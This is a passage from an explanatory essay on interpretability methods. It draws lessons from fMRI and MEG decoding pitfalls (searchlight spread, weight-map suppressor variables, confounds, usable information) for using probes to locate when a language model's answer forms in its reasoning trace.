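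The spread can reach much further in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Researchers estimate activity at thousands of points in the brain from a few hundred sensors, so each estimate is a weighted combination of the same sensor readings. In *Information spreading by a combination of MEG source estimation and multivariate pattern classification*, Sato, Yamashita and colleagues (2018) simulated signals from chosen brain areas, estimated the sources, and trained classifiers on the estimates. The classifiers were accurate both in the true source areas and in areas with no simulated source. A searchlight analysis also found information across wide areas beyond the true sources.

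Even a faint leak of signal from one location to another can make a searchlight map misplace information, because a classifier depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise, and the weights that shrink a leaked signal can shrink the noise too. Reducing the searchlight's radius wouldn't fix this, since the estimate at each point already mixes signals from several locations. In a language model, attention likewise mixes information across token positions before any probe reads an activation.

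### Checking whether the marked voxels are informative

*Searchlight analysis: Promise, pitfalls, and potential* (Etzel, Zacks and Braver, 2013) warns about how researchers interpret searchlight maps. In a 2013 blog post, *searchlight analysis interpretation*, one of the three describes a typical mistake. A researcher finds two significant clusters, X and Y, and writes about what those two regions contribute to the task. But the analysis only found voxels at the centres of informative spheres, so a classifier trained on the voxels of cluster X alone might fail. The two voxels four apart are an extreme case, because the cluster of 23 marked voxels they produce includes neither of them and so contains nothing to decode.

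The researcher could also be wrong if X and Y are informative but so is much of the rest of the brain. *Looking outside the searchlight* (Etzel, Cole and Braver, 2012) demonstrates this problem in a dataset where the marked voxels don't clearly contain more information than the unmarked ones.

Etzel, Zacks and Braver recommend several follow-up tests, which a user of a neuroscience forum lists in *Best practice searchlight analysis*. One is to vary the searchlight's size and the statistic it uses. Another is to decode from the marked region alone, preferably in new data. A third is to remove the marked region and decode again from what is left. The user worried about running out of time to do them all, but they catch different errors. With an ideal classifier, the two simple examples would give these results:

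| Check | One strong voxel | Two voxels, four apart, informative only together |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of three voxels | 123 marked | 23 marked |
| Radius of two voxels | 33 marked | 1 marked |
| Radius of one voxel | 7 marked | None marked |
| Decode from the radius-three cluster alone | Succeeds | Fails |
| Remove that cluster and decode from the rest | Fails | Succeeds |

Decoding from the 23 marked voxels alone, or with them left out, shows that they are the wrong ones. Neither test shows that 122 of the 123 voxels in the other cluster are uninformative, because that cluster also contains the informative voxel. Reducing the searchlight's radius would show this, because the cluster would shrink around that voxel.

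Results from real brains are harder to interpret. If two regions contain the same information, a researcher can remove either one and still decode it, so successful decoding doesn't show that the removed region was uninformative. A researcher who picks a region for its high score and tests it on the same data will also tend to get a good score again by luck, so Kriegeskorte and Bandettini call for separate data for selecting and testing a region.

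Another option is to drop the sphere. Stelzer, Buschmann and colleagues (2014), in *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping*, trained a single linear classifier on the whole scanned volume and mapped the weight it gave to each voxel. They had 15 trials of rest and 15 of finger tapping, far too few to fit a weight for every voxel, so they compressed the data into 29 components before training and converted the component weights back into voxel weights afterward. They then repeated the procedure with shuffled trial labels to find which weights were larger than expected by chance.

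The researchers compared the whole-volume classifier with searchlights of 3, 5 and 7 millimetres on the same data, using voxels only 0.75 millimetres wide. They counted marks in white matter as errors because it consists mostly of connecting fibres. With the two larger searchlights, many white-matter voxels had some of the highest accuracies on the map, while the whole-volume classifier's largest weights were in grey matter, where the cell bodies are. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the larger searchlights' results were not significant, so a larger radius doesn't always mark more voxels.

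Stelzer and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which voxels were informative. The searchlight found most of these voxels but also marked many outside the informative regions, especially when those regions were thin. The weight map marked none outside the regions but missed more of the informative voxels. It is therefore a better choice for researchers who care more about avoiding false positives than about finding every informative voxel.

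Weight maps can mislead too, because they show which voxels the classifier used, and some of those may not respond to the difference between conditions. In Viswanathan and colleagues' simulation of two voxels with mirrored noise, the best linear classifier adds the two responses, so it weights both voxels equally. Yet one of them has the same average response in both conditions and helps only by cancelling the other's noise.

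Kumar, Ellis and colleagues (2020) raise a different objection to the sphere in *Searching through functional space reveals distributed visual, auditory, and semantic coding*. They argue that it biases results towards localized representations because it can only combine nearby voxels. Their functional searchlight groups voxels by how similarly they behave, however far apart they are. This can find information that a sphere would miss, but each score belongs to a group of voxels that may be scattered across the brain, so the method isn't much use for locating information in one place.

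### What a searchlight was built to detect

Much of this criticism concerns conclusions about individual voxels or the exact outline of a blob, which the searchlight's inventors weren't trying to draw. In his thesis, Kriegeskorte set out to find regions of many voxels whose combined pattern contained information about the condition. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini accepted that blood flow blurs, distorts and displaces the pattern, but argued that a reliable difference between two distorted patterns still shows that the underlying activity differs, "even if we forgo claims about the precise spatial structure".

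On this reading, a marked voxel is evidence that the measurements in the sphere around it, taken together, distinguish the conditions. With three-millimetre voxels and a radius of three voxels, all of those measurements lie within 9 millimetres of the centre. If the whole sphere is inside one brain area, the measurements from that area contain the information. If the sphere crosses a boundary, the researcher has to decode from each side separately to find out which area the information came from.

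The size of a blob on a searchlight map depends partly on the searchlight's radius, and a single voxel can produce a blob about the size of a cortical area. A researcher therefore can't take a blob's size as evidence that a whole area is involved, or compare two areas by counting their marked voxels. This undercuts one advantage Kriegeskorte and Bandettini claim for the method, that a few large blobs the size of cortical areas are easier to interpret than a scatter of small patches. An unmarked area may also contain information, because its signal may be too weak for the classifier to detect or spread over more tissue than one sphere covers.

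Smearing the signal before decoding weakens even the claim that the information lies somewhere in the sphere. After heavy smoothing, some of the signal in a sphere comes from tissue outside it, and the information may come from there too. In the MEG simulations, whole regions passed the test although none of the activity that distinguished the conditions came from them.

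## Does pooling over tokens misplace a belief in the same way?

Pooling over tokens can misplace information for the same reason a searchlight can. The decoder uses many measurements, but the researcher records its score at one place. The errors differ from a searchlight's, though, because a trace has only one dimension and a full-prefix reader (a pooled reader that uses every token up to a given position) uses no later tokens.

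### One readable token in a hundred

In a hypothetical trace of 100 tokens, the final answer can be read only from the activation at token 40. As in the example where one informative voxel caused 123 voxels to be marked, we assume that a decoder succeeds whenever its inputs include the informative location.

| Reader | Position that gets the score | Where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single-position reader | The token it reads | 40 |
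| Window of 11 tokens | The middle token | 35 to 45 |
| Window of 11 tokens | The last token | 40 to 50 |
| Full-prefix reader | The last token | 40 to 100 |

The answer appears at token 40, but the centred window already succeeds at token 35, so the answer seems to appear five tokens too early. Recording the score at the window's last token fixes this, but the window then keeps succeeding for ten tokens after token 40.

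The full-prefix reader correctly locates the onset at token 40, but it can't show whether any later token carries the answer. Token 40 stays among its inputs, so its predictions from token 41 to token 100 would be correct whether or not those tokens carried the answer.

This alone can produce a large gap between decoders. If each reader picks one of four options at random wherever it fails, the single-position reader's accuracy averages 25.75% over the trace and the full-prefix reader's averages 70.75%. Boppana and colleagues found the same kind of gap between their linear and attention probes. They also classed 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces as highly confident because the attention probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Pooling may explain some of that steadiness, since early evidence stays in the pool until later tokens outweigh it. The probe can still change its prediction,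 as it did on the Python question.

Pooling can also make a probe detect a change in the model's belief late. If token 40 is evidence for B and token 70 is equally strong evidence for C, a probe that weights them equally scores B and C the same at token 70, and the tie lasts until another token adds evidence for C. A probe can avoid this by giving later tokens more weight, which the position term in EleutherAI's design allows.

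Brain researchers have also used backward-looking windows, in time rather than space. In *Decoding the dynamic representation of musical pitch from human brain activity*, Sankaran, Thompson and colleagues (2018) used MEG to record trained musicians listening to piano tones. They decoded each moment from the five most recent time points, and could tell tones in the musical key from tones outside it by 150 milliseconds after the tone began. They treat onsets measured this way as conservative. When a signal first appears, only the newest of the five time points contains it, so a decoder may need a little longer to detect it.

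### Three weak signals and one threshold

Decoders are rarely perfect, so researchers often define the onset as the first position where accuracy or confidence passes a threshold. This can single out a token that is no more informative than several others.

Suppose there are two equally likely options and that tokens 20, 40 and 60 each carry a weak, independent signal about which one the model will choose. A standard measure of a signal's strength is d′, the distance between its average values for the two options, divided by its standard deviation. Let d′ be 0.8 at each of the three tokens. The best possible accuracy from one of them is

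> accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.4) ≈ 66%

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Adding n independent signals of equal strength multiplies the distance by n but the standard deviation by only √n, so d′ grows by a factor of √n. A full-prefix reader that weights the three tokens equally and ignores the rest would give these results:

| Position | Informative tokens so far | Combined d′ | Accuracy |
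|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 to 39 | 1 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 40 to 59 | 2 | 1.13 | 71% |
| 60 to 100 | 3 | 1.39 | 76% |

With a threshold of 75%, the onset falls at token 60. A reader of the trace might then search the words around token 60 for whatever settled the answer, although token 60 is exactly as informative as tokens 20 and 40 and marks the onset only because it comes last. A threshold of 70% would put the onset at token 40, and 65% at token 20. Scalena and colleagues' rule for forced answers, which places the onset at the largest single rise, would also give token 20 if applied to these scores.

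The full-prefix reader correctly shows that the answer can be decoded with 76% accuracy by token 60, but this doesn't mean the belief forms at token 60. One way to catch this mistake is to decode from pairs of tokens. Any two of the three tokens give 71% accuracy, so no one token stands out from the others.

A mean reader, which weights every token equally, would give quite different results on the same trace. If all 100 tokens have equally large independent noise, the three signals give the mean reader an accuracy of about 56% at token 60. Its accuracy then falls to about 55% by token 100, because the average includes 40 more tokens of noise. A researcher could easily mistake that decline for the model becoming less sure.

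Independence matters in this example. If tokens 40 and 60 repeated token 20's signal, noise included, accuracy would stay at 66% for the rest of the trace and the reader would never reach the threshold.

### Do an attention probe's weights show where the belief is?

An attention probe learns a relevance weight for every token, but looking at which tokens got the most weight, instead of where the score was recorded, may not avoid these problems. Neuroscientists tried interpreting the weights of brain decoders in the same way, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* why this can fail even when the decoder is perfect.

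Their simplest example has two measurement channels. One contains the signal of interest s, mixed with a distractor d such as the heartbeat. The other contains only the distractor:

> x₁ = s + d
>
> x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The best linear decoder therefore has weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equally large even though the second channel contains nothing about s. It gets its weight because it helps remove d from the first channel. The two weights therefore show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

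Haufe and colleagues also give a version in which the channels are moments in time, which is closer to a reasoning trace. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may work best by subtracting activity before the stimulus from activity after it. It would then put a large weight on the earlier period, even though the stimulus had not yet occurred. An early token in a trace could likewise get weight by providing a baseline for a later one.

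In a simulated grid of 64 sensors, they mixed a signal with a much stronger distractor and trained several linear classifiers. The plain classifier's weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true layout of the signal, and penalizing large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained no signal. These weights were stable enough to pass a significance test, so shuffling the labels, as Stelzer and colleagues did for their whole-volume weight map, wouldn't remove them.

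It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to recordings from electrodes in one patient's brain. Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the highest weights, and did so mainly when the signal was weak. They concede that a researcher can't easily tell which situation a real dataset is in. The linear probe's near-chance score on DeepSeek-R1 doesn't settle that question for reasoning traces, because a weak signal is only one possible cause of the score.

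### Weights that cannot be negative

The attention probe's relevance weights come from a softmax, so they are always positive. The probe therefore can't give one token a weight of 1 and another a weight of −1, as in Haufe's example, but this rules out only part of the problem.

One reason is that cancelling noise doesn't always require a negative weight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the case

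> x₁ = y − x₂

where y is the target and x₂ is independent of it. The best decoder simply adds the two channels, with a weight of 1 on each. They call a channel like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction without being informative by itself. The two voxels with mirrored noise in the previous section worked the same way.

The other reason is that the probe multiplies each relevance weight by a token score, v · x, which can be negative. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, and that tokens 40 and 10 hold

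> x₄₀ = (s + d, 0)
>
> x₁₀ = (0, d)

Here s is positive when the model will choose C and negative when it won't, and d is an irrelevant effect of the question's subject. With v = (1, −1), token 40 scores s + d and token 10 scores −d. If the probe gives each a relevance weight of one half, the total is

> ½(s + d) + ½(−d) = s/2

The distractor is gone and the sign of s is intact, so the probe is right every time. But half of its relevance weight is on token 10, whose activation contains no information about the answer.

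This works because the two tokens hold d in different entries of their activations. If both held it in the same entry with the same sign, a probe with one v would give d the same sign at both tokens, and positive weights could only add the two, so Haufe's original example wouldn't apply. But some attention probes, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, have several heads, each with its own relevance weights and v. One head can then read token 40 while another subtracts token 10, even if both tokens hold d in the same entry with the same sign.

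Softmax weights can also mislead about where a belief forms. They always add up to 1, so even at token 20 of the first example, before the answer exists anywhere, some token has to get the most weight. And if several tokens hold the same information, the probe can spread the weight among them or put nearly all of it on one with little effect on its accuracy, so a low weight is weak evidence that a token is uninformative.

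Deleting a token from the probe's input to see whether accuracy falls doesn't help here, because deleting token 10 would bring the distractor back and lower accuracy. Haufe and colleagues make this point about deletion tests in general. Using SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients instead of the weights doesn't help much either. Haufe and colleagues report that these widely used methods of explaining a model's predictions can also credit suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a two-feature version of Haufe's problem and starts from a stricter definition, under which a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

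### Attention weights where the right answer is known

Medical images can be used to test attention weights directly, because experts can mark which parts of an image matter. A tissue slide may have thousands of small patches but only one label, such as whether cancer is present. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) trained a classifier to pool the patches with learned attention weights, much as an attention probe pools tokens. It reported that the weights could be used to find the patches responsible for the label.

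Later results vary widely between datasets. *SGPMIL* (2025) compared the attention weights of several methods with patch-by-patch annotations. The original attention method's weights had an AUC of 0.910 on one collection of slides but 0.560, close to guessing, on another. *Sm* (2024) found that one method gave fairly high weights to both relevant and irrelevant patches, and that two others gave low weights to both. All these classifiers learned from labels for whole images, just as an attention probe learns from one final answer per trace. This training doesn't penalize a misleading weight on a single patch or token if the overall prediction is right.

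The evidence for language models is thinner. In EleutherAI's tests, attention generally spread over more tokens as the researchers added heads, and the patterns were only "sometimes illuminating". In one case, the probe attended to gender-related words in short biographies. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a small network that weights the activations of a prompt's tokens and merges them into one vector. In the examples shown, the network concentrated its weights on a few informative tokens, consistent with an earlier experiment using hand-made weights. The researchers also compared the model's output when given one token's activation with its output when given the merged vector. This is a better test than examining the weights because it tests the tokens one at a time.

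Haufe and colleagues propose a correction along similar lines. In place of each channel's weight, a researcher computes how that channel varies with the decoder's output ŝ:

> aᵢ ∝ Cov(xᵢ, ŝ)

In the heartbeat example, ŝ equals s. The second channel contains only d, which is unrelated to s, so its covariance with ŝ is zero and it no longer appears on the map. In the 64-sensor simulation, corrected maps had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true maps.

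Applying this to a trace is awkward because the correction needs many examples of the same channel. A researcher would have to group tokens by role, such as the full stops that end a calculation. Haufe and colleagues also acknowledge that, for a decoder trained by ordinary least squares, the corrected map is the same as one made by relating each channel to the target separately. In that case the attention probe adds no information about location, and the researcher might as well train good single-position readers instead.

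### A readable token may hold a copy

Reading activations at a single token avoids the errors of pooling, but it can still misplace a belief because attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). A token where the answer is readable may only hold a copy from another position.

Sarfati and colleagues note that an activation holds a compressed and filtered form of the context from preceding tokens. Pooling over a smaller window can't undo this mixing, just as a smaller window can't undo the smoothing of a brain scan.

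Copies may also be easier to read than the original. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from single tokens in Wikipedia passages. The best tokens were determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation marks, and the worst included nouns. The results for determiners, punctuation and nouns held across several model families. The study reconstructed text rather than answers, but it suggests that probes could misplace the onset of a belief in a reasoning trace. In the train example, a probe might read C more easily from the full stop after "16:15" than from the tokens where the model did the sum. The full stop would then appear to be the onset, although the model had already worked out the answer. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers can't assume an activation in the inner layers still corresponds to the word at its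 position.

The model's attention weights are an unreliable guide to what it copied. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined Mistral-7B, a small open model, and excluded the few tokens that absorb attention regardless of the text. Commas, articles and newlines at least 65 tokens back received about a sixth of the remaining attention, but the later position read nothing from them. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), even context tokens that helped later tokens copy a name generally did not store the name.

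The order of the layers can sometimes distinguish a copy from its source. An attention layer uses what earlier positions held after the layer below, so information first present at token 40 after layer 10 can't reach token 45 before layer 11. If C is readable at token 45 after layer 8, it wasn't copied from what token 40 held after layer 10. C could still have come from token 40 if the probe missed it in a lower layer there, or if the model wrote something revealing at token 41, which is available to token 45 from its lowest layers. A researcher would therefore need to check the text between the two tokens as well as the probe scores.

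### Where the comparison with fMRI fails

The critiques of brain maps depend on measurements being blurred and noisy, but researchers can record activations exactly. The "noise" in the three-token example represents everything else that differs between traces, such as the subject of the question or the next word, rather than measurement error. Scanning a brain for longer can average out the scanner's noise, but recording the same trace repeatedly would add nothing. Researchers with a weak probe therefore need more traces or a better probe.

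Errors are also easier to bound along a trace than in a brain map, because information in a trace flows only forward. A searchlight spreads a voxel's information in every direction, and activity in neighbouring tissue can influence the voxel from any side. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a position in a language model can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so copying can cause positions to be marked only after the source.

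The full-prefix reader is more reasonable than the first example suggested, because brains and language models also differ in how they keep information. Activity in a brain area fades unless something sustains or stores it. A language model at token 100 can still attend to what it computed at token 40, without having to carry the answer through every token in between. On this view, the reader's long run of successes from token 40 to token 100 shows that the answer was still available to the model, but not whether the model attended to it.

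Researchers can test where a token gets its information by running the model again with a connection cut, which has no close equivalent in fMRI. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a model that looks at an image and lists the letters of the matching panels, separated by commas. To continue the list, the model has to keep track of the letter it has just written. When the researchers stopped the last comma from attending to that letter, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases. When they stopped the comma from attending to a colon instead, 99.8% of answers stayed the same. The comma evidently got its information about the model's place in the list from the letter before it.

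The same method could test a suspected copy in a reasoning trace. If a probe reads C at token 45, a researcher can block attention from token 45 to token 40 and run the probe again. Failure would be good evidence of copying, but success would be weaker evidence against it, because the model may have more than one route for copying the information. In the panel task, information from the letter reached the comma through attention in two separate ranges of layers, and either range was enough. A researcher who blocked only one could have concluded that the comma didn't depend on the letter.

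## What does a successful decoder show about what a model represents or uses?

Even if a probe reads C from the activation at token 14 of the train example, and further tests rule out a copy from an earlier token, the model may not represent C as its answer there. The same caution applies when neuroscientists use activity in a patch of cortex to decode what a person is looking at.

### The decoder's dictum

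Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that if a decoder can extract information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and that the system uses because of the information it carries. They reconstruct the argument for the dictum roughly like this:

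1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, that activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it, because the brain has to decode its own signals.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the brain can use.
4. Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own way of reading its signals, which many researchers think involves weighted sums. So whatever a linear classifier can extract, the brain can probably extract too.
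5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence that the activity represents the information.

Ritchie and colleagues think the argument fails at step 4. Researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers because they may be powerful enough to extract information that the brain couldn't. But linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy": they use any information that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

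Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where columns of neurons about 2 millimetres wide respond to lines at particular angles. A typical voxel is too coarse to pick out these columns, yet classifiers can tell from fMRI data which way the lines in a picture are tilted. Researchers have suggested that this works because voxels sample the columns slightly unevenly, because V1's map of the visual field has larger-scale biases, or because the edges of the picture produce the signal. V1 does represent the angle of lines, so the dictum gives the right conclusion here, but possibly for the wrong reason.

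Decoding accuracy can also rank brain areas wrongly. In one experiment they cite, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ is specialised for motion.

One reply is that decoding is more convincing when it also predicts behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people judged shapes. Early visual areas contained information about the shape's category whether or not the person answered correctly, but a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, contained it only on correct trials. That suggests people relied on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't think it's enough, because information in an area can correlate with what the brain uses without being in a format the brain can use.

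This objection also applies to reasoning traces, because most probes on them predict a behaviour, the model's final answer. In the train example, the activation at token 8 might predict C because the model has just worked out 15:50, even though 15:50 isn't an answer and the model still has to add 25 minutes.

Ritchie and colleagues would be more persuaded if a psychological model could use the arrangement of activity patterns to predict behaviour. For example, people categorize a picture faster when the brain activity it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary between categories, as a standard model of decisions predicts. A comparable test for a trace would be whether counterarguments are less likely to make the model abandon C when its activation lies further from the probe's boundary between B and C.

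### What linear decoding can show

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, take a more permissive view. They agree that decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation", but think it gives useful clues about the format of the encoded information. If a weighted sum can extract some information from a pattern of activity, a neuron that receives enough of the pattern could extract it too. Neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit".

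They also tie each conclusion to how well the decoder generalizes. A classifier trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would succeed even on activity from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns there. To show that a brain area separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the classifier on animals it hasn't seen. Adding more photographs doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and testing.

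The two papers disagree about whether linear decoding shows that the brain could use the information. Ritchie and colleagues' objection to this inference is a good one for fMRI, because the classifier adds up voxels while a neuron adds up signals from other neurons, so a pattern across voxels may not be available to any neuron. The objection is weaker for language models, because a probe can read exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, and that layer begins by taking weighted sums of them. An attention probe also has nearly the same form as an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions in the model, so if the probe can read C, a single head probably could too.

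A successful decoder doesn't show that the model uses the information being decoded. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and broke its direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The study then removed groups of features to see which changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen partly by how they activated flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those best aligned with the probe. So even an accurate probe can give most of its weight to features that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

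### When a decoder misses what is there

Decoders can also fail to find information that a system clearly represents. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared fMRI with recordings from individual neurons in macaques. The monkeys saw pictures of five men's faces, according to the neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2015). Both methods revealed which way a face was pointing. Neurons in the anterior face patches, areas towards the front of the brain's face-processing system, also carried strong information about whose face it was, but fMRI decoding couldn't recover it.

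The difference was especially clear in one patch, where neurons carried both kinds of information but fMRI revealed only one. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to how the neurons are arranged. Those that respond to the same person's face are only weakly clustered, so each voxel mixes neurons that respond to different people's faces, and the differences in their responses largely average out.

A mean reader could miss a signal that averaging over tokens cancels, which happens if favouring C raises an entry of the activation at some tokens and lowers it at others. A probe on a single activation doesn't have this problem, because its input isn't averaged. A linear probe can also miss information in a nonlinear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable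 linear probes in several languages.

### A confound that averaging hides

*Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed how an uninteresting variable can produce successful decoding even when it seems to balance out across people. Discover's *fMRI*, a magazine article about the work, gives the example of people imagining apples or bananas in a scanner. Some find apples harder to imagine, and others bananas. Activity in a brain area that responds to any difficult task will therefore distinguish apples from bananas in each person, although the area has nothing to do with fruit.

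Suppose this area's activity is two units higher for apples in half the participants and two units higher for bananas in the other half. The average difference is zero, so a conventional group analysis finds no effect. But researchers usually train a separate classifier for each person, which learns the direction of that person's difference. Opposite effects then don't cancel, because accuracy doesn't depend on the direction. If every classifier is 80% accurate, the group average is also 80%.

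Todd and colleagues found this problem in real data. People in a scanner followed two different rules that were equally difficult on average, and decoding identified several brain areas whose activity predicted which rule they were following. Discover reports that this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for each person's reaction times, as a measure of how difficult that person found each rule.

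Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), however, made similar corrections in their own data on task rules in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on decoding. So researchers need to check for this confound, but it isn't a reason to dismiss decoding results in general. Todd and colleagues also limit their criticism to claims that a brain area represents something, and don't object to claims that its activity predicts behaviour.

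### Confounds across questions

For a reasoning trace, it is safer to say that a decoder can predict C by token 14 than that the model represents C at token 14. Studies usually pool traces from many questions, so a probe can predict the answer in several ways without detecting anything like a belief.

A probe can predict a model's answer by detecting the question's topic. Suppose a test has two options per question and equal numbers of law and physics questions. The model chooses A on 60% of the law questions and 40% of the physics questions. It chooses A half the time overall, so a check for a preferred letter would not reveal this pattern. But a probe that detects the topic can predict the model's answer 60% of the time, probably from the first few words of the question.

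The model may also choose one letter more often than the others. If it chooses C on 40% of four-option questions, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts C will be right 40% of the time. Researchers should compare a trained probe's accuracy with this baseline, not with the 25% expected from random guessing.

A probe can also infer the answer from the length of the trace. Suppose a model checks the options in order and stops at the first one it accepts, so traces ending in D tend to be longer. A researcher trains a probe on activations from 30% of the way through each trace, which is token 60 in a trace of 200 tokens and token 300 in a trace of 1,000. If the probe can read a token's approximate position from the activations, it can estimate the length of the whole trace and use that to guess the letter. The researcher has then given the probe information about later parts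 of the trace by choosing positions based on its final length.

These confounds matter most when accuracy is only a little above chance. They are unlikely to explain all of the 87.98% accuracy that Boppana and colleagues' attention probe reached on DeepSeek-R1. A preference for one letter could produce that score by itself only if the model chose that letter almost nine times out of ten. The probe's success on GPQA-Diamond is also evidence that topic isn't the whole explanation. But confounds could easily explain the few points by which the linear probe beat chance, or a small rise in accuracy that a researcher takes as the onset of the belief.

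### Comparing runs of the same question

A researcher can remove many of these confounds by comparing traces for a single question. If the model picks its words with some randomness, it may answer C in 60 of 100 runs and B in the other 40. The topic, wording and order of the options are the same in every run, so they can't help a probe tell the two groups apart.

One question doesn't provide much training data, but the researcher can train the probe on other questions and test it on pairs of runs from this one. The probe is correct on a pair if it scores C higher, relative to B, in the run that ends on C than in the other run. Random guessing would be correct on half the pairs. A general preference for C on this question raises C's score in both runs, so it doesn't improve the probe's accuracy.

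This comparison works only for questions on which the model sometimes changes its answer, which excludes many easy ones. It also can't detect a preference that the question itself produces. At the last token of the question, the activations are identical in every run, so no probe can do better than 50%, even if the model already strongly favours C. A low score at that point shows only that the runs haven't diverged yet.

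Comparisons across questions can detect early preferences of this kind, but they are subject to the confounds. Rerunning each question with its options in a different order helps. If 16:15 is option C in one version and option A in another, a probe that follows the model's answer should change letters when the answer does, while a probe that has only learned to link topics with letters should not.

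Runs of the same question can still differ in length and text. A run that ends on C probably discusses C more, and the probe may be detecting that.

### Why "the information is present" is nearly empty

A model that always chooses its highest-scoring next token will give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. The prompt therefore fixes the answer before the trace begins. Information theory measures what one variable X reveals about another variable Y with

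> I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If the model chooses each of four options equally often, H(Y) is 2 bits. Knowing the prompt leaves no uncertainty, so the prompt contains all 2 bits. The full prefix at token 14 also contains 2 bits, because it includes the prompt.

By this measure, the belief doesn't form at any particular point in the trace. Ivanova and colleagues note that the same problem affects comparisons between layers. If every input produces a distinct activation at each layer, a powerful enough probe can extract the same features from all of them. For the trace, random sampling changes this conclusion somewhat, because the prompt then fixes only the probability of each answer and the trace adds information about how the random choices turned out.

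A more useful measure takes the decoder's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. The message contains all the information in the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't. They therefore define information relative to a class of decoders, V:

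> H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all decoders f in V
>
> I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f assigns to the true answer y given x, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders without x as input. If V contains every possible decoder, the result is ordinary information.

Suppose V contains only linear probes on a single activation, and a researcher tests them on many questions like the train example. At the token where the first half of the sum is done, the best probe might assign each option a probability of 25%, which leaves the full 2 bits of uncertainty. At the token where the model has to produce the arrival time, the best probe might assign the right option 80% every time. The remaining uncertainty is then −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the activation there contains 1.68 bits of usable information.

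Processing can't increase ordinary information about the answer, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase usable information, as decryption does. When the model does the sum, it makes information usable to a linear probe that couldn't use it before. So the claim "the answer becomes readable at token 14" is meaningful if the researcher specifies the class of decoders, because the answer may become readable to a different class at a different token.

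Usable information is defined using the best decoder in the class. An experiment has only the decoder that training found, and a badly trained one will tend to underestimate usable information. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using a finite sample. The bound tightens with more examples and loosens with more flexible classes of decoder, so flexible probes generally need more traces.

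Usable information also offers a way to handle confounds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a version that measures what an activation adds to another variable W:

> I_V(X → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | X, W)

W could be the topic, the length of the trace or the words written so far. In the law and physics example, knowing the topic reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.97 bits. If the probe relied only on the topic, its activations would not reduce the uncertainty any further. Controlling for W only removes confounds that the researcher has thought of and measured.

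### What control tasks rule out

A flexible probe can get a high score by learning the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label out of 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They then defined

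> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

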